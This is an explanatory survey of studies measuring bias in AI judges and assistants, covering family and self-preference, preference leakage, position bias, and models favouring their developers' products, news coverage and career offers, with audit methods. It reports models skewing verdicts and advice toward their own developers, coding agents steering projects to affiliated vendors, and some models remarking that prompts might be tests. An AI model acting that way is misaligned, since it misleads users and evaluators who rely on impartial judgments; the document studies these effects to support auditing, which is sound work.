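In a fully crossed test, every judge family assesses every candidate family on the same requests. Awuni and colleagues ran one with four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and 194 open-ended requests from three public test sets. It works as follows:

1. Collect one answer from each family to every request.
2. Pair the answers. Four families make six pairs per request.
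3. Show each pair to a judge from every family, in both orders. This gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.
4. Score a candidate 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and average the two orders.
5. Average these scores for each combination of judge and candidate.

The result is the judge's support for that candidate, and 0.5 means the candidate wins half the time. Each of the 16 combinations has 582 observations, one for each request and opponent. Since the two candidates in each comparison split one point, a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

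There are two ways to look for favouritism in these figures. The row-wise difference compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. The column-wise difference compares different judges' support for the same candidate.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Its own judge's average support for other families | Row-wise difference | Other judges' average support for it | Column-wise difference |
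|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last figure is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

By the row-wise difference, Qwen's judge is strongly biased and Yi's isn't biased at all. By the column-wise difference, the two are equal.

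### Why the row-wise difference misleads

Because a judge's four support figures add up to 2, its support for its own family determines its average support for the other three. The row-wise difference is therefore 4/3 of the amount by which a judge's support for its own family exceeds 0.5. This amounts to the raw self-win rate applied to a family, and it has the same flaw of counting a strong family's deserved wins as favouritism.

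The algebra shows how large the error is. Write the support that judge *j* gives candidate *c* as

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b<sub>c</sub>* + *γ<sub>jc</sub>*

Here *b<sub>c</sub>* is the candidate's general strength, the distance between 0.5 and its average support from all four judges. The term *γ<sub>jc</sub>* is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. The strengths add up to zero across candidates, and the *γ* terms add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate. For a family *f*:

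- its own judge gives it 0.5 + *b<sub>f</sub>* + *γ<sub>ff</sub>*;
- that judge gives the other three families an average of 0.5 − *b<sub>f</sub>*/3 − *γ<sub>ff</sub>*/3, so the row-wise difference is 4/3 × (*b<sub>f</sub>* + *γ<sub>ff</sub>*);
- the other three judges give family *f* an average of 0.5 + *b<sub>f</sub>* − *γ<sub>ff</sub>*/3, so the column-wise difference is 4/3 × *γ<sub>ff</sub>*.

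Only the row-wise difference includes the candidate's strength. Qwen's answers had an average support of 0.563, so their strength of 0.063 adds 0.084 to the 0.076 lift, giving a row-wise difference of 0.160. Yi's answers averaged 0.440, which subtracts 0.080 and cancels almost all of the same lift. Across the four families, the row-wise differences correlate at 0.95 with Bradley–Terry strength.

Both differences average 0.067 across all four families because the strengths cancel out. The choice between them matters only for identifying which family's judge is biased, but that is usually the question in an audit.

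The column-wise difference can also mislead, because the other judges may have favourites of their own. If every judge gives its own family 5 extra points, it has to take about 1.7 points from each of the three rivals. The column-wise difference is then 6.7 points, although each family gets only 5 more from its own judge than it would from a fair one. A family whose own judge is fair can also show a small lift if a rival's judge marks it down.

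### How firm the 6.7 points are

The global lift of 6.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole requests, because verdicts on the same request aren't independent. The lifts for Gemma, Yi and Qwen are all clearly above zero. Llama's is less certain, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.0 points.

The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. The main run used compressed versions of the models, and a second run with smaller, uncompressed judges gave almost the same global lift, 6.6 points. But in that run Gemma's lift rose to 11.5 points and Qwen's fell to 3.7, with an interval that extends just below zero. Removing Qwen's judge from the main analysis reduces the global lift to 3.7 points. Across 72 variations in the choice of requests, the size of the judges and the treatment of ties, the lift ranged from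 3.9 to 23.1 points.

The paper states that no judge assessed its own text, but doesn't specify which size of model in each family wrote the answers. The main run used larger judges, the second run used smaller ones, and both sets judged the same answers. Unless some other model in each family wrote those answers, one of the runs must have included judges assessing their own work.

The human check is weaker evidence than it appears. Two raters labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed with a kappa of only 0.48. The researchers had dropped a third rater, who agreed with the others far less. On the pairs where the two raters agreed, the four judges' combined verdict matched theirs 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched 42.1% of the time. In a logistic regression, sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds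 of winning by about 1.45 before adjustment for the human verdicts and 1.47 afterwards.

The crossed design almost guarantees that stability, so it is weaker evidence here than it would be in most studies. Each answer is judged by one model from its own family and three from other families, so good and bad answers are already spread evenly between the two groups. Adjusting for quality could hardly have changed the result, whether or not the human labels were accurate. The labels would be more useful for testing whether a judge's extra support for its relatives is deserved. If Qwen's judge favours Qwen's answers mainly where people prefer the other answer, the support is undeserved. If not, the judge may be detecting merit that the others miss, or applying a preference that it shares with its relatives. Part of the extra support correlates with how predictable the text is to the judge, which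 may help to explain the support but doesn't show that it is deserved.

### What reversed verdicts reveal

Ordinary inconsistency can't explain why these judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed.

Suppose an unreliable judge compares two answers once in each order, and picks the one it prefers with probability *p* each time, whatever the order. The verdict reverses if the judge picks that answer only once, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% at *p* = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50% at *p* = 0.5. The reversal rate across a mixture of easy and hard pairs can't exceed 50% either, because no single pair's rate does.

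If a judge instead decides by position, picking the first answer with probability *q*, swapping the order of the answers changes the winner whenever the judge picks the same position both times. The probability of this is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below 50% and reaches 100% for a judge that always picks the first answer.

Gemma's judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected if it ignored the answers' content and picked the first one 88% of the time. Yi's reversed on 53.4%, Llama's on 47.3% and Qwen's on 42.1%. Without Gemma, the average would have been 47.6%, so an auditor should report each judge's rate as well as the average. A judge with a rate below 50% can still be biased by the order of the answers. If it always picked the first answer on 40% of pairs and judged the rest perfectly, it would reverse on only 40%.

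The judges' verdicts didn't depend only on the order of the answers. Overall, they picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. If they had done so regardless of content, swapping the order would have reversed the verdict for at least 65% of pairs.

A pair counts as a tie if the judge's verdict reverses when the order of the answers is swapped, so only about a fifth of the pairs that Gemma's judge assessed can contribute to its lift. That lift is still the largest of the four. On the pairs where order made no difference, the global lift was 21.1 points, about three times the main estimate.

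Awuni and colleagues rightly don't treat 21.1 as the true figure. Removing the ties would by itself raise 6.7 points to only about 15 if reversals were spread evenly. The rest of the increase must come from which pairs and judges remain, since Qwen's judge keeps many more pairs than Gemma's. The main estimate measures how much family preference reaches the final verdicts, and it probably understates how strongly the judges favour their own family.

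### Adjusting scores for quality and leniency

When judges give scores instead of choosing winners, some are more generous than others, which can look like favouritism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 grade agents' explanations of how parts of neural networks work. For description quality, the Gemini judge scored the Gemini-based agent 0.07 higher than the GPT judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also scored the Claude-based agent 0.09 higher and the GPT-based one 0.10 higher, so it was just more lenient.

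The study reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. But on task accuracy, each judge scored the agent built on its own model 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did, while both gave Claude the same score. The ranking didn't change, but the scores still show a small lean towards each judge's own model.

*Play Favorites* separates leniency, quality and favouritism with a regression. In simplified form, it models a judge's score for an answer as

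score = *leniency* + *β* × *human score* + *γ* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *λ* (if a relative wrote it)

The slope *β* shows how closely the judge follows the human scores. Suppose a judge has a leniency of 0.15, a slope of 0.8 and a family bonus of 0.02. When people score an answer at 0.9, this judge will score it at 0.87 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.89 if a relative did. Since *γ* applies only to the judge's own answers and *λ* only to its relatives', the regression estimates self-preference and family preference separately.

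Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 requests and then judged all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Only the GPT and Claude judges gave their relatives extra credit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, favoured Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models, because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, which is comparable to the self-preference the study measured.

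Unlike the column-wise difference, this method depends heavily on the human scores. If they miss part of the real difference in quality, the regression will attribute the rest to family, and strong families will seem to favour themselves. Agreement between the raters was poor, at 0.28 on a scale similar to kappa. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but identical scores are more likely by chance when nearly every score is high.

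The result survived some checks. When the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from a family of judges left out of the analysis, the GPT and Claude families still showed a clear preference. Adding answer length to the regression made almost no difference. Errors in the human scores therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they may have enlarged it.

### Family preference with checkable criteria

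Pombal and colleagues tested whether a rubric with strict criteria leaves less room for favouritism, using 12 judges from five families. They looked only at criteria that an answer failed and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as passed. To measure family preference, they divided a judge's average error rate for its relatives, excluding itself, by its average error rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference.

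A computer can check the criteria in two of the three test sets. IFEval has 541 prompts with mechanically checkable instructions. In LiveCodeBench, the judge predicts whether a program would pass a given test, and running the program gives the correct answer. A computer can't check HealthBench's criteria in this way, so the reference verdict is a majority vote of five models, one from each family.

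| Judges | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (three judges) | 1.03–1.04 | 0.94–1.27 | 1.02–1.22 |
| Llama 4 (two) | 1.06–1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Qwen 3 (three) | 1.04–1.18 | 1.15–1.41 | 1.00–1.06 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B | 1.16–1.50 | 8.95–11.91 | 1.10–1.37 |
| Claude 4.5 (two) | 1.07–1.10 | 1.62–1.70 | 0.89–0.91 |

Objective criteria don't prevent judges from favouring related models. On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On IFEval, every ratio was above 1, though most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. On HealthBench, the Llama and Claude judges were harder on their relatives than on other models.

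GPT-5 judged 97% of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly, so its errors are rare, and its high ratio of 11.91 could mean a rise from about 0.5% to 6%. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled individual criteria, and a program that fails one test often fails others for the same reason.

The ratio is a row-wise measure, comparing how one judge treats different candidates, so it may partly reflect how hard each candidate's mistakes are to find. Strong models tend to fail in subtle ways that any judge may miss. GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B are each other's only relatives in the study, and both write good code. As a judge, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's programs but only 5.97 for its own. This difference is easier to explain if GPT-5's mistakes are harder to find than if relationship is the cause.

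The researchers tested whether difficulty explained judges' preference for their own programs by comparing only programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's self-preference remained high in most groups. GPT-oss-120B's fell from 5.97 to 1.13 among the hardest programs, so difficulty could explain much of its family ratio too.

Pombal and colleagues report every judge's HealthBench scores for every candidate, adjusted for leniency, so judges can be compared on the same candidate. The smallest Gemma judge rated the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 8.5 points too high on a 100-point scale. The nine judges from other families rated it 0.9 points too low on average, and the largest Gemma judge rated it 0.6 points too low. Most of the apparent family preference among the Gemma judges comes from the smallest one.

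### Image captions and hidden relatives

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for family preference among models that process images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for the same 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

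The researchers' method, Philautia-Eval, starts with the average score each judge gave each model's captions and standardises these averages twice. Standardising by judge removes differences in how lenient judges are and how widely they spread their scores. Standardising by caption-writer then removes differences in quality. The final number is how far a judge's opinion of a model lies from the other judges' opinion of it, in standard deviations, which is similar to the column-wise difference.

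Every judge favoured its own captions, and some also favoured relatives. LLaVA-1.5 gave its two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, scores of 1.40 and 1.30. Four models that use a version of Qwen as their language component mostly favoured one another, with positive scores in 9 of the 12 combinations. Only one higher level of mutual support occurred among the 495 possible groups of four. These Qwen-based models come from different organisations, so they would have counted as unrelated if families were defined by developer.

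These scores show which judges stand out but not how much a leaderboard would change. If the judges almost agree about a model, a tiny difference can amount to several standard deviations. With 12 judges, a score can't go beyond about 3.3 in either direction, and a single extreme judge makes the others look moderate. LLaVA-1.5's score for Qwen2.5-VL was −3.25, close to that limit. Removing LLaVA-1.5 from the analysis raised Qwen2.5-VL's preference for its own captions from 0.49 to 0.93.

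Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, though their developers have no obvious connection. Similar training data could explain this, but no one outside the companies can check.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage reaches a model through its training data. To measure it, Li and colleagues trained copies of the same small "student" model on answers from different "teachers", then had the teachers judge the students.

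In one test, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash each taught a copy of Mistral-7B, and both then judged the two students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher than the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% higher than their average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

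When the students are fairly evenly matched, as here, the leakage score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points. The calculation is again column-wise, because it compares two judges' opinions of the same student. But with only two judges, the score can't show which one is biased, so the researchers had people compare the students' answers to 100 requests. Measured against those human judgements, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama-3.3-70B the least.

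The main experiment used three teachers and two student models:

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

(Each figure is an average over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.)

The effect doesn't depend on Gemini alone, although all the large scores involve it. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its pairing with GPT-4o had scores of 10.4% and 11.7%, while its pairing with Llama had scores close to zero. A low score may mean that two models pass on similar habits as teachers or have similar tastes as judges, so it doesn't show that either is impartial. The scores are also somewhat unstable. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7%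 to 38.7%.

Leakage also varies with how the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. The next table gives the GPT side of each test, and every test had a matching Gemini side.

| Relationship | Who wrote the training data | Who judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 23.6% |
| Descent | A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o | 19.3% or 22.3% |
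| Same family, same series | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

The two figures for descent come from using the same prompts as before or new ones. Leakage is almost as large after an extra generation of descent, but much smaller when the judge is a more distant member of the same family. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a much weaker judge, and its low leakage score may partly reflect an inability to detect the habits in question.

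Leakage depends on how the student learns. Training on the teacher's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%. Training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and placing four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt gave −2.7%. Leakage was weakest for mathematics and stronger for writing and programming. It also grew with the proportion of the training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold.

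These are laboratory conditions, and there is little evidence from real leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on OpenAI models' output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three models is a very small sample, and any general difference between how GPT-4 and people judge answers could have the same effect.

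Asking the judge doesn't help to detect leakage. When the researchers showed the three teachers pairs of answers and asked which one came from their own student, the teachers were right between 29.8% and 52.0% of the time, no better than guessing. BERT, a much smaller language model trained for the purpose, identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%, so the students' text does carry traces of their teachers. To use such a classifier, an auditor needs sample text from the teachers and must therefore know which models they are.

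The check is simpler for a team that trained the candidates itself. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, tests whether a Claude judge favours models trained on text that Claude wrote. It compares the Claude judge's scores with a control judge's and flags a bias only if the difference is in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excludes zero. The same rule applies to family preference, for which the main control judge comes from neither candidate's family. An outsider can still run a crossed test and look for judges that favour a supposedly unrelated model, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 did with each other, but the test won't show whether shared training data is the reason.

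## Testing whether a model favours its developer's products and methods

A judge can have a conflict of interest even when neither it nor a related model wrote the text it reads. Suppose a laboratory asks Claude to rank five methods for making AI systems safer, one of which comes from Anthropic, Claude's developer. People wrote all five descriptions, so self-preference and family preference can't explain the ranking. If Claude ranks Anthropic's method first, it may be showing developer preference, but the method may also be the best of the five.

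### The residual test

The test is whether a developer's model rates the developer's method differently than other developers' models do. As with model families, one judge's ranking isn't enough, because a good method should rank highly with every model.

In an invented example, a developer's model scores its developer's method 9.0 out of 10 and four other methods 6.5 on average, a lead of 2.5 points. Models from other developers score them 7.2 and 6.1, a lead of 1.1 points. The residual is the difference between the two leads, 1.4 points.

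The same figure comes from comparing the models one method at a time. The developer's model scores its developer's method 1.8 points higher than the other models do. But it also scores the other four methods 0.4 points higher, so 0.4 of the gap is general leniency:

residual = (9.0 − 7.2) − (6.5 − 6.1) = 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4

The next step is to calculate the residual for every other method.

| Method (invented scores) | Developer's model | Other models | Gap | Gap less leniency |
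|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 9.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| A | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

On methods A to D, the developer's model disagrees with the others by at most 0.3 points after the correction, so 1.4 is far outside its usual range. If the other residuals had run from −1.5 to 1.5, the same 1.4 would only mean that this model often has unusual opinions. (The residuals for A to D are slightly too small, because each method contributes to the 0.4. Leaving a method out of its own average makes its residual a third larger.)

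By chance, the developer's method would have the largest of five residuals one time in five, so a single set of methods is weak evidence. The probability of this happening by chance in three independent sets of five is 1 in 125.

As in the crossed design for families, the other models may favour their own developers' methods, which would make the 6.1 too high and the residual too large. The simplest solution is to use models whose developers have nothing on the list.

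*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) calculates a similar residual from the data of Laurito and colleagues, in which models chose between texts, and checks whether chance could explain it. After adjusting for how popular each writer's text was across the models and how readily each model chose such text, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. Of the 120 ways to match the five models with the five writers, 17 gave a figure at least as large, so chance could easily explain the result. The author runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.

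A preference that every model shares cancels out of the residual. In the same data, for example, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. A residual of zero therefore means only that the developer's model agrees with the others, and they could all be wrong.

### Hiding and swapping the names

A residual of 1.4 could arise without favouritism if the developer's model was trained on more text about its developer's method, including text about strengths that the description leaves out. Changing the names helps to distinguish this from favouritism.

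To hide the names, the auditor replaces every method and company name with a neutral label and collects new scores from all the models. Suppose the residual falls from 1.4 to 0.3. The auditor then swaps the developer's name with the name on method A. If method A's residual rises from 0.2 to 1.3 under its new name, and the developer's own method stays at 0.3 under method A's name, the developer's name is worth about 1.1 points wherever it appears. (These figures are invented too.)

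| Residual with true names | With names hidden | With names swapped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Disappears | Follows the developer's name | Favouritism towards the name |
| Positive | Remains | Stays with the method | Better knowledge of the method, or a taste for the developer's approach |
| Positive | Shrinks | Splits between the two | A mixture of both |
| Negative | Disappears | Follows the developer's name | Undue harshness towards the developer |
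| Negative | Remains | Stays with the method | Better knowledge of the method's faults, or a dislike of the approach |

If the residual stays with the method, the auditor can give every model the same detailed results and have them score the methods again. If the other models' scores rise towards 9.0, those models probably lacked information that the developer's model already had. If the gap remains, a preference for the developer's approach becomes more likely. An independent trial of the methods would be better still, because it would supply a reference verdict.

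Hiding a method's name doesn't help if the model can identify the method from its description. After scoring, the auditor should ask each model who developed each method, and analyse the cases where it answers correctly separately. Famous methods are also hard to relabel convincingly, so swapping labels works best with new or little-known ones.

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking the same question with and without the source, as a simpler version for everyday use. Comparing the answers shows whether the source affects that model's answer. It doesn't show whether the model favours its own developer, because other models may react to the same name in the same way.

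### Tests with identical answers

An even stricter test is designed so that the candidates are equal in quality. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four answers to each question and randomly labelled them as the work of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Two coding agents, which are models that can use files and tools, then picked the best answer to each question. Since the labels were random, an unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time.

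Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's agent, both preferred the labels of stronger models, perhaps as a shortcut for judging quality. They also favoured their own developers, though less strongly. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the Claude 3 Opus label 37% of the time and the GPT-4o label 26%. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general requests but not on proofs. A belief that one model is more capable could produce this preference without any bias towards the developer, so the researchers asked for capability ratings separately. The ratings didn't match the choices. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, both became unbiased.

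*The Quiet Bundling*, a study of the same two coding agents, found no such favouritism in grading. The agents graded 25 pieces of Python code, each attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude Code gave about the same grades to code labelled as Claude's and code labelled as Codex's. Codex graded code labelled as its own slightly higher than code labelled as Claude's, and both agents gave the highest grades to code labelled as human. The two studies used different versions of the models, but the difference in task may matter more. A slight preference can decide a choice between equally good answers, but it may be too small to change a grade.

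### Company news and careers advice

Finke and Casper ran a residual test on their negative news stories, 206 in all, and registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the responses. They asked each model about the stories with 25 different prompts, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Judge models then scored how favourable each response was, and a regression separated the influences. In simplified form:

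favourability = *average* + *model* + *story* + *judge* + *prompt* + *θ* (if the story is about the model's own company)

The *model* term accounts for some models being more forgiving in general, and the *story* term accounts for some stories being less damaging. *θ* measures how much more favourable a company's own models are to it after these adjustments. It would be 1 if a company's models were entirely favourable to the company and entirely unfavourable to all other companies.

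| Company | *θ* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The judges scored responses from 1 to 5, and xAI's result corresponds to about 0.6 points on that scale, which is substantial for a model that has to remain believable. Adjusting for the models' knowledge cutoffs barely changed the results, so unfamiliar news doesn't explain them.

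For all four companies whose models showed a significant effect, the newest model tested was the least partial. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at detecting tests. At least 23 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Finke and Casper found no partiality when the models acted as judges, but the judges weren't told which company's model had written each response.

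The experiment doesn't show why the four companies' models behave this way. A company may have intended the behaviour, or it may be a side effect of training on company documents. Finke and Casper also consider a third possibility, that a model has developed on its own the goal of protecting its developer's reputation.

Betley and colleagues found developer preference in advice that wasn't about the developer. In one test, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly pessimistic when the company was Google. Some responses treated the question as one about the named company, which would justify different answers for different companies. That justification is weaker in another test, where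 the user asks whether any company will reach human-level AI with language models, and the company name appears only as a tag on a quoted post. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still leaned towards Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaned against Google.

In a third test, the user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another. They ask only for research papers on how much an interesting job matters, with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. Every citation could be accurate, so checking them might not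 reveal the bias.

Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic. Most other models did so in less than 1%. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic reports high overall honesty in recent Claude model cards, which it publishes with its models, but argue that the tests in these cards don't capture this kind of bias. However, they developed most of their own tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse relative to other models.

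### Product recommendations

Dubash and Friedler judged product rankings against benchmark results instead of other models' opinions. Their prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational matters. An average advantage of 0.2 positions is equivalent to moving the company's product up one place in one of every five rankings. The effect is small for a single user but could matter across millions of recommendations.

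Unlike the residual test, the benchmark standard would detect a preference that all models share, but it can confuse reputation with favouritism. OpenAI's models promoted their own company the most, but OpenAI also makes the best-known chatbot. If models from Anthropic and Google rank OpenAI's products too high by a similar amount, the cause is OpenAI's fame. Both measures are therefore worth calculating.

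Models from different developers can give very different answers when asked which AI assistant to use. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, and other companies' models named it in 15%. Parikh discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 helped to run the tests and draft the paper, though a bias towards Anthropic is unlikely to have encouraged it to report this result.

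The pattern doesn't extend to every product. Models in general tend to recommend alternatives to market leaders. For instance, they tend to name Chrome as an example of a browser but recommend Firefox. Google's models recommended Chrome and Google's search engine even less often than other companies' models did (a negative residual), which is evidence that they are harsher on these products. A Gemini model recommending Firefox is not enough to show this, because most models do the same.

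Parikh also found a reason to doubt that models from other companies are always independent. Tulu 3 8B is an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. In one stage, it learned from pairs of answers that GPT-4o had rated. The data contained almost no brand recommendations, yet afterwards Tulu's choices had moved 8 percentage points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The comparison is approximate because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. But if a judge can pass on its preferences between brands of running shoes, it may also pass on a preference for its developer's products. An auditor who used such a model as a control would then underestimate the residual.

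### Services in computer code

A model writing a program may have to choose a provider for services such as file storage or translation, and its own developer can be one of the options. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-1.5-Flash used Google's services up to 2.43 times as often as Amazon's, but models from other developers favoured Google too. To detect developer preference, a researcher has to measure how much more often Gemini chooses Google than models whose developers are not among the providers do.

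In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies offer comparable services. They tested ten models whose developers are linked to one of those companies, and used three models without such a link, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, as controls. For each scenario, they calculated how often a model chose its affiliated company's services and subtracted how often the controls chose them. They call the average difference vertical integration bias.

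In one scenario, where programs send messages to each other, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and every other model used Google's. This is evidence of bias in Amazon's models but not in the Gemini models, because the controls also chose Google's service.

The researchers gave each model single coding tasks, then had most of the models build ten-file projects as agents. The figures are percentage-point differences from the controls.

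| Model | Affiliated company | Single tasks | Agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below zero | 16.3 |

Six of the ten models had a significant positive bias on single tasks. All seven affiliated models that worked as agents had a positive bias, and for six of them it was significantly larger than on single tasks. Testing a model with isolated prompts may therefore underestimate its bias as a coding agent.

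Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce bias. For agent projects, it lowered Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6. Nova Pro may not have generated rival services as options until the prompt listed them, but that can't explain the increase in Gemini's bias.

Early choices also tended to spread through a project. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file of 75.6% of projects. In those projects, the score for Google's presence averaged 90.3% across four later files with unrelated tasks. The researchers describe this as a possible path to vendor lock-in, where switching to another company becomes difficult. But programmers often have good reasons to keep to one provider, such as having only one account to manage. The 90.3% is an average score, not a difference from the controls, so it measures how long a choice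 lasts but not how much favouritism contributed to it.

A model may use its affiliated company's services more than the controls do because it uses large cloud companies' services more in general, while the controls choose independent tools. Calculating the same difference for rival companies would reveal this, as the residuals for methods A to D did in the invented example. If Gemini also chose Amazon more often than the controls did, some of its apparent preference for Google would be a preference for large providers. The OpenAI figures also depend on counting Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own, which was reasonable when the two companies were close partners but may become less so.

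### Identity and the surrounding product

The same model can favour its developer in one product and not in another. Companies usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, which often names the model and its developer. Software that calls the model directly through an application programming interface (API) may not include these instructions.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports an experiment on the ChatGPT website that failed to replicate through the API. GPT-4o was given a list of positive and negative words and asked to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. On the website, 98.4% of its choices favoured GPT. Through the API, only 52.7% did, close to chance, apparently because GPT-4o had no stable information about which model it was without the system prompt.

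The researchers used this gap to tell the model, in a single line, either its real identity or a competitor's. The model then sorted words between company names. The table shows how often its choices favoured its real developer.

| Model and comparison | With its true identity | With the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% |
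| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% |

Each model's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so better knowledge of the developer can't explain these reversals. The models even favoured an invented company when the prompt told them they were that company's model.

Sorting words is very different from making a decision, so Lehr and colleagues also had the models rate a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot. The effect was much smaller than in the word-sorting task. When GPT-4o had its true identity, it gave 5.74 out of 7 to security software built on GPT and 5.62 to the same software built on Gemini. With Gemini's identity, it gave the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. On average over the two identities, GPT-4o slightly preferred the Gemini version, and each identity shifted the difference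 by about 0.2 points towards the matching product.

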